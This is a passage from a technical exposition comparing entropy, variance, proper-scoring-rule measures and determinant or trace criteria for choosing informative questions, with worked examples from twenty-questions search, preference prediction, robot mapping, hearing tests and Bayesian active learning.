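The mean squared error of any estimate d is σ² + (μ − d)², which is at least σ², so the limit applies to every estimate. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least the effective length divided by 4.13.

The variance equals the limit for a normal density, and is 1.4 times the limit for a uniform density and 2.3 times for an exponential one. Low entropy therefore means a small error for these common shapes. For the two slivers, the limit is 0.002²/17.08, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the variance of 0.25 is about a million times as large.

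A small error requires low entropy, but no entropy is low enough to guarantee a small error. A typical error of 0.01, for example, requires an entropy of −4.6 bits or less. But if each sliver were only a billionth wide, the entropy would be −29 bits and the variance would still be 0.25.

### The error after many noisy answers

*Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* combines this limit with channel capacity. If each answer lowers the expected entropy by at most C bits, the expected entropy after n answers is at least h₀ − nC, where h₀ is the entropy at the start. Because 2^(2h) curves upward as a function of h, its average is at least its value at the average entropy. For one unknown, the expected squared error is therefore at least

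2^(2(h₀ − nC))/(2πe),

however the questioner chooses the questions. When 15% of answers are wrong and X starts out uniform between 0 and 1, the typical error after 100 questions is at least 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the expected squared error, but only for a method due to Burnashev and Zigangirov. The questioner divides the interval into small cells and repeatedly asks whether X lies below a cell boundary near the median. If the estimate is within a chosen tolerance Δ of X, the squared error is at most Δ². Otherwise, it is at most 1. For an error rate ε, the probability of missing by more than Δ is less than e^(−nc)/Δ, where c = ½ − √(ε(1 − ε)). Choosing the best Δ gives an expected squared error of at most 1.89 e^(−2nc/3).

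When 15% of answers are wrong, c is 0.143, and the typical error after 100 questions is at most 0.012. The lower limit would allow the typical error to shrink tenfold about every 9 questions, while the upper limit guarantees this only every 48. Despite this gap, the limits show that the error falls exponentially with bisection.

Other questions that are equally good for entropy have no such guarantee. Under the dyadic policy described earlier, the n-th question asks for the n-th binary digit of X. With 15% errors, each digit still has variance 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 after its one answer. The n-th digit contributes 0.1275/4ⁿ to the variance of X, which sums to 0.0425 over all digits, so the typical error never falls below about 0.21. After 100 questions, the expected entropy is −39 bits under both policies, but bisection has located the target, while the dyadic policy still has a 15% chance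 of putting it in the wrong half.

The remedy is to repeat the early questions, but a questioner minimizing expected entropy would ask new ones instead. After ten dyadic questions, asking for the first digit again gains 0.21 bits and lowers the expected variance by 0.0105, while asking for the eleventh digit gains 0.39 bits but lowers the expected variance by only 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. Bisection avoids this conflict. Every set with the right probability gives the same expected entropy, so a questioner can choose among those sets by variance.

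### Predicting a person's choices

Some problems call for a measure of error other than squared error. Pallone and colleagues want to predict which of n new items a person would like best, and their second measure is the probability e of a wrong prediction. They use Fano's inequality to derive a lower bound on e.

Let W be the person's true favorite among the new items. Someone who has the prediction could find W in two steps. They first ask whether the prediction is right, which takes at most 1 bit. Only if it is wrong do they ask which other item it should be, which takes at most log₂ n bits. The uncertainty about W that remains after the answers is therefore at most 1 + e log₂ n. The answers also cannot give more information about W than about the person's weights θ, which is at most kC bits after k answers. Writing H(W) for the initial uncertainty, these two facts give

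e ≥ [H(W) − kC − 1]/log₂ n.

Suppose eight new items are equally likely to be the favorite, so H(W) is 3 bits, and each answer reduces it by 0.39 bits. The lower limit on the error starts at 67%, while the actual error is 87.5%. The limit falls to 28% after three answers and is negative, and therefore uninformative, after six. With two new items, H(W) is at most 1 bit, so the limit is never positive. A tighter version replaces the 1 bit allowed for whether the prediction is right with the actual entropy of that outcome. For two equally likely items, it gives a minimum error of 15% after one answer and 3.5% after two, but is uninformative after three.

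Pallone and colleagues conclude that lowering the entropy of θ is necessary for lowering the error. As with squared error, though, lowering the entropy does not guarantee a lower error. They show that a reply's information about W equals its information about the true answer to the question asked, minus the information it would still give someone who already knew W. A question therefore helps only as far as its answer bears on the predictions the questioner will need to make. If nearly all the new items differ only in price, a reply about color can lower the entropy of θ by 0.39 bits but barely improve the predictions.

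### Entropy pursuit against a rule that targets the error

To see how much this matters in practice, Pallone and colleagues simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers from 2014. They represented each paper as a short list of features using a topic model, which describes a document by its mix of subjects. For the prior over a reader's weights, they fitted a normal distribution to a sample of papers, reasoning that people who read academic papers also write them.

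They compared entropy pursuit with a rule called knowledge gradient, which picks the question that most reduces the expected probability of mispredicting a choice between two random papers. Both rules are greedy, and each considered 15 randomly drawn papers at a time. The results are averages over 100 runs. In the main comparison, readers named their true favorite with probability α = 0.7 and otherwise picked at random from the papers shown. Each rule did better on its own measure, as expected, but the differences were small. The two also performed similarly at other noise levels and with more informative priors.

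Knowledge gradient needs far more computation than entropy pursuit. With 15 papers, there are 105 possible pairs to show. Entropy pursuit scores each pair once, while knowledge gradient checks each pair against each of the 105 possible test pairs, which takes 11,025 calculations. With about as many calculations, entropy pursuit could choose among all the pairs from 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues think it would then very likely do better than knowledge gradient, but they gave both rules the same 15 papers and did not test this.

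The similar results are good evidence for entropy pursuit in this kind of problem. However, the questions and the tests came from the same collection of papers, so the answer about one pair was likely to be informative about others. The simulation does not cover cases where the questions and the later predictions concern different things.

A greedy rule that targets the error also has a weakness. Suppose the questioner is 90% sure that a person prefers item A to item B, and 15% of replies are wrong. A reply of "B" lowers the 90% only to 61%, so the prediction is A whatever the reply, and the expected error stays at 10%. A greedy rule based on this error alone therefore gives the question no value, although it reduces the expected entropy by 0.15 bits. But asking it twice reduces the expected error to 4.8%, because two replies of "B" would change the prediction. Averaging over many test pairs,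 as knowledge gradient does, reduces the problem, since some of the pairs will be close to even.

### Pairs or longer lists

The two measures differ more clearly on how many items to show. With m items and the symmetric noise used in the simulations, the most information one answer can provide is log₂ m minus the entropy of the answer when the true favorite is known. For α = 0.7, this gives the values found earlier, 0.39 bits for two items and 0.66 bits for three.

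If α stays the same, the information gained per answer grows with the length of the list, without limit. An answer about a list of 1,000 items would provide 6.1 bits, although no one could pick their favorite out of 1,000 as reliably as out of two. If adding a third item lowered α from 0.7 to less than about 0.54, pairs would be better even when judged by entropy. Pallone and colleagues therefore advise against using entropy pursuit to choose the length of the list.

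In their simulations, lists of three did lower the entropy faster than pairs, but they lowered the prediction error faster only when there was little noise and the prior was vague. With more noise or a more informative prior, pairs did better, and with high noise the questioner learned nothing useful about the person's preferences from lists of three. A plausible reason is that the tests were all choices between two papers. The answer to a list of three does not show which of the two losing papers the person prefers, and noisy answers may lower the entropy without changing many predictions. Pallone and colleagues point out that real people become less reliable when they have more options, but this cannot explain the results because the simulations compared pairs and threes at the same α.

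### Measures that take distance into account

Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, study predictions about ordered categories, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent. They compare two predictions that both have an entropy of 1.32. One has a variance of 1.62, while the other, which gives high probabilities to both extremes, has a variance of 3.25. A lender who is unsure whether a customer's credit is poor or excellent risks a much worse mistake than one who is unsure whether it is poor or fair. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore want a measure of uncertainty to be highest when the probability is split evenly between the two extremes, whereas entropy is highest when all categories are equally likely.

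Variance has the property they want, but it requires numbers for the categories, and they doubt that the steps between ratings are equal. One of their alternatives splits the scale at each point in turn, measures the uncertainty about which side the true rating is on, and combines the results. They compared measures on 23 standard datasets and seven from a carmaker's handling of goodwill claims, letting a program decline to answer the cases that a measure rated most uncertain. The split-based method and measures of dispersion from the social sciences did better than entropy. Because the task was to decide when to abstain, this is only indirect evidence about choosing questions.

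The same idea works for a continuous unknown. Let F(t) be the probability that X is at most t. The variance of the yes/no answer to "is X at most t?" is F(t)(1 − F(t)), and adding this up over every threshold gives

∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dt = ½ E|X − X′|,

where X′ is an independent copy of X. This is half the average distance between two values drawn from the belief, and it has the same unit as X.

It is also the expected loss that remains after the best report under the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which weather forecasters use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) derives measures of uncertainty from the CRPS, just as variance comes from squared error and differential entropy from the logarithmic score. For a normal belief, the measure is σ/√π. Like the logarithmic score, the CRPS is strictly proper,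 but it is not local, because the loss depends on how far from the true value the report places probability.

A strictly proper score can still be insensitive to distance. For example, Fishkov and colleagues also include the quadratic score, whose remaining loss is −∫ p². Like entropy, this integral stays the same when you rearrange the pieces of the density.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes a wider family called kernel scores. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of values. The remaining loss is minus the average similarity of two independent draws from the belief. Adding the average similarity of a draw to itself makes the measure zero at certainty, and no question can change this added term on average. The kernel xx′ then gives the variance, and if X cannot be negative, the kernel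 min(x, x′) gives the CRPS measure. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), two values count as similar if they are within about ℓ of each other.

The table compares expected reductions for the three questions about a uniform X, with ℓ = 0.1 for the Gaussian kernel.

| Question | Entropy (bits) | Variance | CRPS measure | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.083 | 0.19 |
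| Middle half | 1 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Tenth binary digit | 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The middle-half question has some value under both the CRPS measure and the Gaussian kernel, but none under variance. The tenth digit has almost no value under either the CRPS measure or the Gaussian kernel. These two measures rank the two slivers differently. The CRPS measure is 0.25 for the slivers and 0.17 for the uniform belief, so the slivers are worse, as they are under variance. The Gaussian kernel gives 0.50 for the slivers and 0.77 for the uniform belief, so narrowing the answer to two sharp candidates is progress under that measure. Both measures are close to zero for a single stretch 0.002 long, which has the same entropy as the slivers.

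The Gaussian kernel is a reasonable compromise for a questioner who can say how close is close enough, since ℓ sets that distance. But it treats all distances much larger than ℓ the same, so if ℓ is a centimeter, a mistake of a kilometer counts no more than a mistake of a meter. The framework also includes a kernel version of the logarithmic score, whose remaining loss is a kind of entropy. With ℓ = 0.1, the two slivers have an entropy of 1 bit by this measure, which matches the one yes/no question still to ask. If they were only 0.05 apart, their entropy would be 0.32 bits.

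Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, prove how a kernel's properties determine the way the resulting measure behaves, such as how sensitive it is to the tails of a distribution. They test several kernels on tasks including active learning and find that the trade-offs differ between kernels, so they offer guidance on matching the kernel to the task.

Another candidate is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Researchers have used it to measure uncertainty in classification, and Bülte and colleagues, in their earlier paper on axioms, suggest extending this to continuous outcomes. The simplest extension would measure a belief's distance from certainty, meaning from the nearest distribution that puts all its probability on one point. This adds little, because the average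 distance to that point is the mean absolute error around the median, and the average squared distance is the variance.

A questioner could instead value an answer by how far it moves their belief. On average, the lower-half question moves a uniform belief by 0.25, the middle-half question by 0.125 and the tenth digit by 0.0005, which is a sensible order. But these distances do not add up as expected reductions in a loss do. Asking for the first binary digit and then the second moves the belief by 0.25 and then 0.125, or 0.375 in total. Asking which quarter X is in gives the same knowledge but moves the belief by only 0.29, so by this measure the questioner would seem to learn more by splitting one question into two.

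Like variance, all the distance-based measures can rank questions differently after a nonlinear change of scale. The proof that the greedy rule is optimal for noisy questions does not cover these measures.

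## Several unknowns at once

With one unknown, a low-entropy belief can allow a large error only if it has separate peaks or long tails. When there are two or more unknowns, even a belief concentrated in a single solid region can allow a large error, because joint entropy (the differential entropy of all the unknowns together) is the logarithm of a volume, and a region with a tiny volume can still be long in one direction.

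### Twenty questions about a point on a square

Suppose the target is uniform on a square with sides of length 1, all answers are reliable, and each question halves the range of one coordinate. Every answer halves the remaining area, so the joint entropy after 20 questions is −20 bits, however the questioner divides them between the coordinates. The total variance, the sum of the two coordinates' variances, depends heavily on that division.

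| Questions about x and y | Range left for x | Range left for y | Joint entropy (bits) | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.00000095 | 1 | −20 | 0.083 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.000031 | 0.031 | −20 | 0.000081 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | −20 | 0.00000016 |

Each question removes three quarters of the variance of the coordinate it is about. A questioner who greedily minimizes total variance therefore always asks about the coordinate with the wider range, and ends up asking ten questions about each. Entropy pursuit doesn't favor either coordinate, because every question reduces entropy by one bit.

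Entropy pursuit works badly when the coordinates differ in noise. If answers about x are always right and 15% of answers about y are wrong, a question about x yields 1 bit and a question about y yields 0.39 bits. The questioner therefore always asks about x and learns nothing about y.

### A loss that covers each coordinate

Jedynak and colleagues recognized this drawback and proposed replacing the joint entropy with the larger of the two separate entropies, max(h(X), h(Y)). This is 0 bits for the first row of the table, −5 for the second and −10 for the third. They considered the exact problem, minimizing the expected value of this loss after a fixed number of questions, too hard to solve. Instead, they solved the easier problem of making the loss fall as fast as possible per question in the long run.

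Their proof assumes that each question concerns only one coordinate and that the prior treats the coordinates as independent. Each reply then changes the belief about one coordinate and leaves the other alone. Let C₁ and C₂ be the channel capacities for questions about x and y. If a fraction a of the questions concerns x, the entropy of x falls by at most aC₁ per question on average, and the entropy of y by at most (1 − a)C₂. The larger entropy falls fastest when these two rates are equal, which requires

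a = C₂/(C₁ + C₂), and gives a common rate of C₁C₂/(C₁ + C₂).

The balanced plan asks more questions about the noisier coordinate. If the capacities are 1 bit for x and 0.39 bits for y, it asks 28% of the questions about x and 72% about y. After 100 questions, each entropy has fallen by about 28 bits and the joint entropy by about 56 bits. Asking every question about x would lower the joint entropy by 100 bits. When the capacities are equal, the balanced plan also minimizes the expected joint entropy.

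The policy that Jedynak and colleagues analyze picks a coordinate at random with these probabilities, then asks a dyadic question about it. They prove that no other policy has a faster long-run rate, even one that reacts to the answers. But random choice wastes some questions over any finite run. With equal capacities of 0.39 bits and 100 questions, the coordinate asked about less often gets about 46 questions on average instead of 50, which leaves its entropy about 1.6 bits higher. A questioner can avoid this by alternating between coordinates on a fixed schedule. Their formula for how much the loss fluctuates around its long-run path appears to omit the effect of random choice. With symmetric errors, it predicts no fluctuation proportional to the square root of the number of questions, although the number of questions about each coordinate varies on that scale.

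Even with the new loss, dyadic questions whose answers are wrong 15% of the time leave a lasting chance of putting each coordinate in the wrong half, however low its entropy. The loss also compares the entropies of two different unknowns, so if one is a position and the other a time, the result after a fixed number of questions depends on the units chosen for each, although the long-run rate does not.

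A loss based on the separate entropies of X and Y can also undervalue a useful answer. Learning that X and Y are almost equal can leave both entropies, and therefore the loss, unchanged, even though the questioner can then learn about both unknowns by asking about one.

### Determinant and trace

For a normal posterior, joint entropy has a simple formula. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each unknown on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. With d unknowns and mean μ, minus the logarithm of the density is

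−ln p(θ) = ½ ln[(2π)ᵈ det Σ] + ½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ).

The average of the product (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since Σ⁻¹Σ is the identity matrix, this average is d, and so

h(θ) = ½ ln[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ].

Minimizing the entropy of a normal posterior means minimizing the determinant of its covariance matrix. Statisticians call a design that does this D-optimal, and one that minimizes the trace (the total variance) A-optimal. *Clusterization in D-optimal designs* (2020) defines D-optimality more generally, as maximizing the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the expected information gain. For a linear model with a normal prior, this is equivalent to minimizing the determinant.

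The contours of a normal density with two unknowns are ellipses. The determinant of the covariance matrix is the product of the variances along the two axes of the ellipse, and the trace is their sum. A long posterior with variances of 0.01 and 1 has a smaller determinant but a larger trace than a round one whose variances are both 0.15.

| | Long posterior | Round posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 0.01 | 0.0225 |
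| Entropy (bits) | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Trace | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) distance from the mean | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The long posterior has lower entropy because its ellipse has a smaller area, but the round one has lower variance because its typical error is about half as large.

Both measures belong to one family, which the statistician Jack Kiefer described and *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) applies to robots that explore unknown places. With λ₁, …, λₙ for the variances along the axes, the measure is

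[(λ₁ᵖ + … + λₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average variance. As p tends to 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the determinant, and as p grows it approaches the largest variance. For the long posterior, the value is 0.505 at p = 1 and 0.1 at p = 0, while the round one stays at 0.15 throughout. The ranking changes at about p = 0.16. (The robotics literature often calls the case p = 1 T-optimality and uses "A-optimality" for p = −1.)

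The same difference appears when a questioner chooses an instrument. If the instrument returns a weighted sum vᵀθ plus normal noise with variance s², the two expected gains are

½ log₂(1 + vᵀΣv/s²) bits for entropy, and |Σv|²/(s² + vᵀΣv) for the trace.

The reduction in entropy depends only on the ratio of the signal's predicted spread to the noise. Suppose X has variance 1 and Y has variance 0.01. An instrument that measures X with a noise variance of 1 lowers the entropy by 0.5 bits and the total variance by 0.5. An instrument that measures Y with a noise variance of 0.001 lowers the entropy by 1.73 bits but the total variance by only 0.009. Entropy pursuit selects the second instrument, although the questioner already knows Y fairly well.

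When the models are linear and the noise is normal, neither measure is easier to plan with than the other. *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* explains that the covariance matrix then doesn't depend on the values the instruments return. A questioner can therefore calculate the matrix at every future step before taking any readings, and minimize whichever function of it they choose.

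### Units and reference points

The trace has a serious problem when the unknowns are of different kinds. Suppose the long and round posteriors concern the position and time of an event, in meters and seconds. The trace then adds squared meters to squared seconds, giving 1.01 for the long posterior and 0.30 for the round one. Measuring position in centimeters instead multiplies its variance by 10,000, so the traces become 101 and 1,500.15. The long posterior now ranks as better because its trace is smaller, although nobody's knowledge has changed.

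The determinant gives the same ranking in both cases, because the change multiplies both determinants by 10,000. More generally, replacing θ with Aθ for an invertible matrix A changes the covariance matrix from Σ to AΣAᵀ, which multiplies its determinant by (det A)². This factor is the same for every posterior, so the ranking does not change.

The trace can also depend on which point serves as the origin, even if all the unknowns are lengths. For example, suppose a surveyor can measure only four of the six distances between four markers along a road, and each measurement has an error variance of 1. A ring plan uses the distances 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. A triangle plan uses 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, plus 3–4 as the only link to marker 4. The surveyor treats one marker as the origin and estimates the positions of the other three.

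| Origin | Trace, ring plan | Trace, triangle plan | Determinant, ring plan | Determinant, triangle plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 or 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Marker 3 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Marker 4 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ring plan always has the smaller determinant, but the triangle plan has the smaller trace if marker 3 is the origin. Each determinant here is 1 divided by the plan's number of spanning trees, which are the smallest sets of measurements that still connect every marker. The ring plan has four spanning trees and the triangle plan has three. According to *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, researchers have proved related results for robots' maps and use them to avoid calculating with large matrices.

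These examples make a good case for entropy when the units or origin are arbitrary. When they aren't, the trace's dependence on them can be useful. A surveyor who needs distances from marker 3 in particular should prefer the triangle plan. Someone who knows how many seconds of error are as bad as one meter can put that rate into a weighted trace. Entropy needs no such rate because it counts every halving of a standard deviation as one bit, whether the starting value is a kilometer or a millimeter.

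### Comparisons in robot mapping

Researchers have argued about the determinant and the trace most directly in active SLAM. In SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), a robot maps a place while working out its own position in it. In active SLAM, the robot also chooses where to go, either to see new areas or to revisit known ones and correct its accumulated error.

According to *RAVEN* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first use of these criteria in the field relied on the area of error ellipses, which amounts to the determinant. Sim and Roy (2005) then argued that the usual exploration methods had the wrong objective. They had a robot choose its moves greedily, updating its plan as observations came in, and found that minimizing the trace (the A-optimal measure) gave a more accurate map than existing approaches. This is direct evidence for the trace, though perhaps not surprising,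 because a map's accuracy is a matter of distance, which the trace measures and the determinant does not.

The determinant can also be too small for a computer to represent. With 200 unknowns that each have a variance of 0.01, it is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Its value also depends on the number of unknowns, so a robot cannot easily use it to decide when a growing map is good enough. Carrillo and colleagues showed in 2012 that Kiefer's version solves both problems. In this example, it is the 200th root of the determinant, which is 0.01. Entropy never had the rounding problem because it uses the logarithm of the determinant, here −921.

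*Active SLAM* (2022), a review of the field, describes a comparison in which the determinant gave more useful information about the robot's uncertainty than the trace or joint entropy. Carrillo and colleagues later added an argument from monotonicity, the requirement that a robot become less certain of its position when it moves without observing anything. They concluded that only the determinant guarantees this. According to Chen and colleagues, that finding established the determinant as the most appropriate of these criteria, and much subsequent research has used it.

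The trace can fall while the determinant stays the same. For example, a robot has a sideways position error with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters and a heading error with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). The correlation between them is −0.9, so if the robot is too far to the left, it is probably pointing to the right. After it drives 1.8 meters straight ahead, the new sideways error is the old one plus 1.8 times the heading error. If driving adds no error, the variance of position falls from 0.04 to 0.0076 and the variance of heading stays at 0.01. The trace falls from 0.05 to 0.018, while the determinant stays at 0.000076.

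This does not obviously count against the trace. The robot's estimate of its sideways position is more accurate after the drive, to within about 9 centimeters, because the two errors tend to cancel. The trace reflects this smaller error, although the robot has gained no information, as the determinant shows.

Later work also weakened the argument. *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* reports proofs that monotonicity depends on how the robot represents its errors. If it uses a differential representation, which describes an error as a small movement away from the estimated position and heading, all the usual criteria are monotonic. *Active SLAM* adds that with one common absolute representation, only the determinant and Shannon entropy are monotonic. The determinant is therefore safer for a robot with an absolute representation, but these results don't contradict Sim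 and Roy's finding that using the trace produced more accurate maps.

Adding the entropy of a robot's map to the entropy of its position causes a different problem. Many systems do this because the exact joint entropy is too hard to compute. A map with 10,000 squares, each equally likely to be empty or blocked, has an entropy of 10,000 bits. Halving the uncertainty in each of the robot's two coordinates and its heading removes only 3 bits. The sum therefore favors exploring new areas almost regardless of how lost the robot is, even though a lost robot will record its observations in the wrong squares.

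Engineers usually correct this with hand-tuned weights or a formula that sets the balance automatically. Chen and colleagues instead score each route separately on the expected time to finish exploring and the expected information about the robot's path, and let the user set a priority between 0 and 1. This number still has to be chosen by hand, but it is easier to understand than a weight on bits. Chen and colleagues tested the system on a small drone, in simulation and then in real flights. In simulation, it balanced speed and accuracy better than the existing planners they compared it with.

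### Nuisance parameters

Joint entropy also counts information about unknowns that the questioner doesn't care about. Write θ for the unknown of interest and λ for a nuisance parameter. By the chain rule, the gain from an answer Y is

I(θ, λ; Y) = I(θ; Y) + I(λ; Y | θ).

Entropy pursuit maximizes the sum, so it can select a question that is informative only about λ.

Tests of perception can have more than one unknown, because people sometimes miss even a loud tone through inattention. The audiologist who wants to find a patient's hearing threshold θ may also not know the probability λ of such a lapse. The patient reports hearing a tone of level x with probability (1 − λ)/(1 + e^(−(x − θ)/4)). Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 28 or 32 decibels, and the lapse rate is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The audiologist can play a tone at 30 decibels, close to the threshold, or at 80,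 which anyone who is paying attention will hear.

| Expected reduction in | Tone at 30 decibels | Tone at 80 decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint entropy (bits) | 0.047 | 0.123 |
| Entropy of the threshold alone (bits) | 0.032 | 0 |
| Total variance, lapse rate as a fraction | 0.174 | 0.003 |
| Total variance, lapse rate as a percentage | 4.1 | 28.6 |
| Variance of the threshold alone | 0.174 | 0 |

Entropy pursuit on both unknowns selects the loud tone, which gives no information about the threshold. Total variance has the same fault, but whether it shows depends on the units used for lapses. Total variance selects the better tone if the audiologist records lapses as a fraction, but the loud tone if they record them as a percentage.

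The remedy is the same for both measures. The audiologist first averages over the possible lapse rates to get the probability of each reply for a given threshold, then judges each tone only by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the threshold. Robotics researchers call a similar approach focused active inference. *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* notes that this approach generally takes more computation, because the program has to remove the other variables from the posterior before evaluating it.

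Ignoring uncertainty about the nuisance parameter can bias the estimate. Suppose the audiologist assumes a lapse rate of 2% when it is 30%, and keeps playing tones at 30 decibels to a patient whose threshold is exactly 30. The patient will report hearing 35% of them. Under the audiologist's assumption, that implies a threshold of about 32.4 decibels, and more tones make the audiologist more confident in this wrong value. Yu, Wang and colleagues describe a related problem for robots in *Learning What Matters*. Many of a robot's parameters barely affect what it can observe, but those a designer leaves out can still influence its exploration and distort the measure of information.

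A greedy questioner can also go wrong by looking only at the unknown of interest. Suppose the person answering either always tells the truth or always lies, with equal probability. A "yes" to the left-half question is then equally likely wherever the target is, so the question has no expected gain about the target, in entropy or in variance. A control question with a known answer would reveal whether the person lies, but it has no expected gain about the target either. The greedy questioner therefore sees no value in any question, although the two together would give a full bit about the target.

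Joint entropy works well here. Each question with two equally likely answers gains one bit about the target and the person's honesty together. Since honesty accounts for at most one bit in total, ten such questions gain at least nine bits about the target. Any nuisance parameter with only a few possible values can likewise account for only a few bits, however many questions are asked. A continuous one, such as a lapse rate that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, has no such limit, because the questioner can always estimate it more precisely.

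### Making the prediction the unknown

In machine learning, all of a model's parameters may be nuisance parameters, because the user only wants its predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore measure information about predictions directly. Their model learns to predict a label Y for an input x, such as the digit in an image. They draw a target input x* at random from the kind of inputs that the model will have to handle, and write Y* for its label. Their criterion, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, is the information that one label gives about the other, averaged over the targets:

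EPIG(x) = E[I(Y; Y* | x, x*)].

For classification, choosing the input with the highest EPIG is the same as minimizing the expected logarithmic loss on a random target after the next label arrives.

Information gain about the parameters, which BALD uses, can favor a different question from information gain about a prediction. Suppose the model is a straight line, a + bx, where a and b have independent normal priors with variance 1, each reading has a noise variance of 1, and the goal is to predict a new reading at x = 0. Measuring at x = 10 gains 3.3 bits about a and b but only 0.004 bits about the new reading. Measuring at x = 0 gains 0.5 bits about a and b and 0.21 bits about the new reading. Total variance also favors x = 10, because a reading there lowers the sum of the variances of a and b by 0.99, compared with 0.5 for a reading at x = 0.

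The fault does little harm when the model is a straight line. If readings can be taken anywhere from −10 to 10, BALD selects −10 next, and the variance of a after both readings is 1/3, the same as after two readings at 0. Bickford Smith and colleagues observe that parameters and predictions are closely linked in linear models, so learning about one usually means learning about the other. In more flexible models, the link can be very weak.

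The proof uses a Gaussian process, where the unknown is a whole curve and readings far apart give almost no information about each other. The goal is to predict the curve between 0 and 1. The learner takes M readings, at M, 2M and so on up to M². Each reading's noise variance equals the prior variance of the curve, so each reading gives about half a bit of information about the whole curve. As M grows, the total information gain rises without limit, while the gain about the part between 0 and 1 tends to zero.

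Their experiments suggest that similar failures happen in practice. The first experiment used artificial data with two features and two classes. The learner started with two labels from each class and chose further inputs from a pool until it had 50, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. BALD performed worse as the pool grew from 100 to 100,000 inputs. A larger pool contains more unusual inputs, and BALD tends to select those at the extremes. With the largest pool, it did far worse than choosing inputs at random, while EPIG performed well.

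Both criteria were also tested on three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, using a random forest and a neural network, with 300 labels and 20 runs each. EPIG gave clearly higher accuracy in some of these tests and about the same accuracy in others.

A third set of experiments used images of handwritten digits. In one version, the pool contained all ten digits equally often. In another, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, although the final test used all ten equally. In the last, the task was only to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained every digit. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions. Its advantage over BALD was by far the largest in the last one, where most of the pool was irrelevant. It kept most of this advantage when the learner had no separate examples of the targets and drew them from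 the pool instead.

These are good results for a change that leaves the model untouched, but they cover only classification. EPIG also takes more computation than BALD. With K posterior samples and M sampled targets, the work for classification grows with M times K, compared with K for BALD. MacKay's 1992 criterion for learning the height of a curve in some region is a precursor to EPIG. It averages the information gain over a fixed set of inputs.

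EPIG has the problem of the unit square when numerical outcomes have no noise. Nothing then limits the information gain from one prediction, so the average gain can be high because the learner knows that prediction extremely well and the rest hardly at all. In classification, the entropy of the label limits the gain. A label with ten possible classes has an entropy of at most 3.3 bits, so once the learner can predict it, no further gain is available from that target and other targets become more valuable. Noise in a numerical outcome has a similar effect.

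*Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) extends the approach beyond labels to the choice of physical experiments. But aiming for a broad target sometimes leads to better predictions than aiming for a narrow one. In the tests by Yuh and colleagues described earlier, choosing questions by the joint gain about an equation and its parameters led to the best predictions. A learner who doesn't yet know the right equation may need to find it before any prediction is reliable.

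### When one number is enough

Choosing the right unknown removes irrelevant parameters from both measures, but it doesn't settle how to weigh two unknowns that both matter. The questioner wants both coordinates of the point on the square, and joint entropy still treats a long strip and a small square of the same area as equally good. For the place and time of an event, total variance still depends on the units. The questioner can avoid both problems if they need only a single number calculated from the unknowns.

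Suppose a cart starts from an uncertain position at an uncertain time and moves at a known speed v, and the questioner only wants to know where it will be at noon. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the position at noon is the variance of the starting position plus v² times the variance of the starting time. This is 0.01 + v² for the long posterior, which has variances of 0.01 m² in position and 1 s² in time, and 0.15 + 0.15v² for the round one.

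The cart's speed supplies the conversion between seconds and meters that was missing before. Below about 0.41 meters per second, the long posterior gives the better prediction of the cart's position at noon, and above that speed the round one does. Because this position is a single normally distributed unknown, entropy and variance give the same ranking, whether it is measured in meters or centimeters.
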